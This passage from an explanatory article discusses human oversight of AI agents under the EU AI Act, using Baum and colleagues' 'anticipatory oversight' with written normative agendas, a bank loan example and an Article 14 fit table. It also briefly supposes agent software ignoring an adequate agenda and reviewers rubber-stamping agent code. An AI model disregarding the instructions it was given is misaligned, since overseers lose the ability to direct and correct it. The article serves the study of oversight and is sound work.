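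The reviewers may have got used to agents' code and stopped looking closely. They may also have had good reason to approve more of it, because the agents received updates during the year that could have improved their code. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so they could not tell. They suggest rotating reviewers, taking a second look at long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers which defects appeared later. The last would help most in finding out whether reviewers were approving better code or missing more mistakes.

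People are still heavily involved at some companies that build agents. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. This figure counts a one-line instruction the same as an hour of rewriting, so it doesn't show how well people oversaw the work. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements can be true, because an agent can speed up work that a person still directs.

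### Setting conditions before the agent acts

If people supervise poorly while an agent is working, they can do more beforehand and afterwards. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. They start from the automation research of Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring an agent's every step would defeat the purpose of using one, so most of the effort has to move to planning, instruction and learning.

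A manager who delegates to an employee does something similar. But the employee already understands much of what the manager expects, from training and from working in the organisation, and the manager can clear up misunderstandings in conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on this with an agent, so the person responsible has to write the expectations down. They call the document a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, shown here with examples for the bank.

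| Part of the agenda | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes and their priority | Complete the file and propose a sound decision; accuracy comes before speed |
| Boundaries | Query the credit and land registers, but never search social media |
| Considerations | Parental leave does not make an income unreliable; freelancers should not wait longer than employees without good reason |
| Conditions for involving a person | Documents contradict each other, or one group's average wait exceeds another's by two days |

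Most considerations have exceptions. A low income last year usually counts against an applicant, but less if parental leave explains it, and the leave matters less if she does not plan to return to work. Since nobody can list every exception, the agenda starts incomplete. The bank runs the agent, inspects what it did, revises the agenda and repeats these steps. If an inspection found that freelancers received three document requests on average and employees received one, the bank might let the agent accept a tax assessment in place of 12 invoices.

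For this to work technically, the bank must be able to express reasons and exceptions in a form the agent can use, staff must be able to compare the agent's actions with the agenda, and revisions must take effect quickly, without retraining the whole model.

Baum and colleagues admit that agendas and inspection reports can become mere show. A bank can test for this using their criterion that the agent's behaviour must change when the agenda changes. It could run 100 old applications from freelancers before and after adding the rule about tax assessments. If the agent asked for just as many invoices as before, the new rule would not be affecting its behaviour.

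Under the proposal, whoever sets the agenda must also explain any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. She is to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If the software ignored an adequate agenda, the provider must answer for the harm, and both may owe a full explanation for it. An applicant would then still have someone to question even if no officer had opened the file.

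Baum and colleagues developed their account for one person who supervises agents, and they leave institutions, shared oversight and groups of negotiating agents for later work. At a bank, the risk department, loan officers and board would all shape the agenda, and the account does not yet settle which of them is accountable.

### Does anticipatory oversight satisfy Article 14?

Baum and colleagues consider their proposal compatible with Article 14. They match their technical conditions to the abilities that Article 14 requires, more closely for some abilities than for others.

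| Ability in Article 14 | What the proposal offers | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Records that staff can compare with the agenda | Well, if staff can cope with the volume |
| Remain aware of automation bias | No matching condition | A gap, since inspectors may accept an agent's explanations too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | An agenda that preserves reasons and exceptions | Partly, because the reasons given to an agent may not be those behind its output |
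| Disregard, override or reverse an output | A revisable agenda, along with automatic handovers to a person | Partly, because a new agenda changes later decisions but does not undo an earlier one |
| Intervene or stop the system | The same, with safeguards outside the agent | Well, but because of the safeguards, not the agenda |

If the agent rejects a freelancer on Monday and the bank improves the agenda on Friday, the next freelancer benefits, but the first still needs an officer who can reopen her file. An agenda alone would therefore not satisfy Article 14, though it plausibly could if combined with held letters, a stop switch and a way to reverse decisions. Baum and colleagues present the two kinds of oversight as complements, so this limits their claim without refuting it.

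### What the draft guidelines mean for agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its definition of an AI system covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy", which seems broad enough to include them. An agent that evaluates people's creditworthiness is high-risk for the same reason as the simpler loan system is.

A general-purpose agent that can book travel, write code and assess loans is harder to classify. The general principles in the European Commission's draft guidelines do not mention agents, but they cover systems with many purposes. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it, so a vendor could not promise to automate "any office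 task" and rely on small print that rules out credit decisions.

This reading makes it harder for vendors to leave all the responsibility to their customers. It could also bring many general agents under the high-risk rules, including those that nobody uses for lending. Under the draft, vendors can avoid those rules only if they describe the limits clearly and keep to them in all their material. Splitting the work among several agents does not avoid the rules, because the draft's test is the joint influence of linked agents on the decision.

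If a vendor has consistently excluded lending as a use of its agent and a bank uses the agent for lending anyway, the bank becomes the provider. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing a detailed agenda for an agent that is already high-risk could be a "substantial modification", which would also make the bank a provider. A rule that freelancers may submit a tax assessment looks like ordinary use, while an agenda that gives the agent new powers to approve loans might not. If the threshold were too low, a bank could avoid legal risk by giving its agent fewer instructions, which would weaken oversight.

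How providers and deployers should divide the work is also unsettled. Baum and colleagues suggest that writing the agenda could fall under the deployer's duties in Article 26, while the provider has to build an agent that can follow it. They leave open whether providers should supply default agendas. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the responsibilities of providers and deployers, which may settle some of this. Outside the EU, the British government called in November 2026 for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

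Baum and colleagues believe that current agents probably do not meet their three technical conditions, and that organisations should not use agents for high-risk decisions until they do. They do not call earlier use illegal, because Article 14 requires measures in proportion to the risk, the autonomy and the context. An agent that only gathers documents for an officer could meet that requirement long before one that sends rejections by itself.
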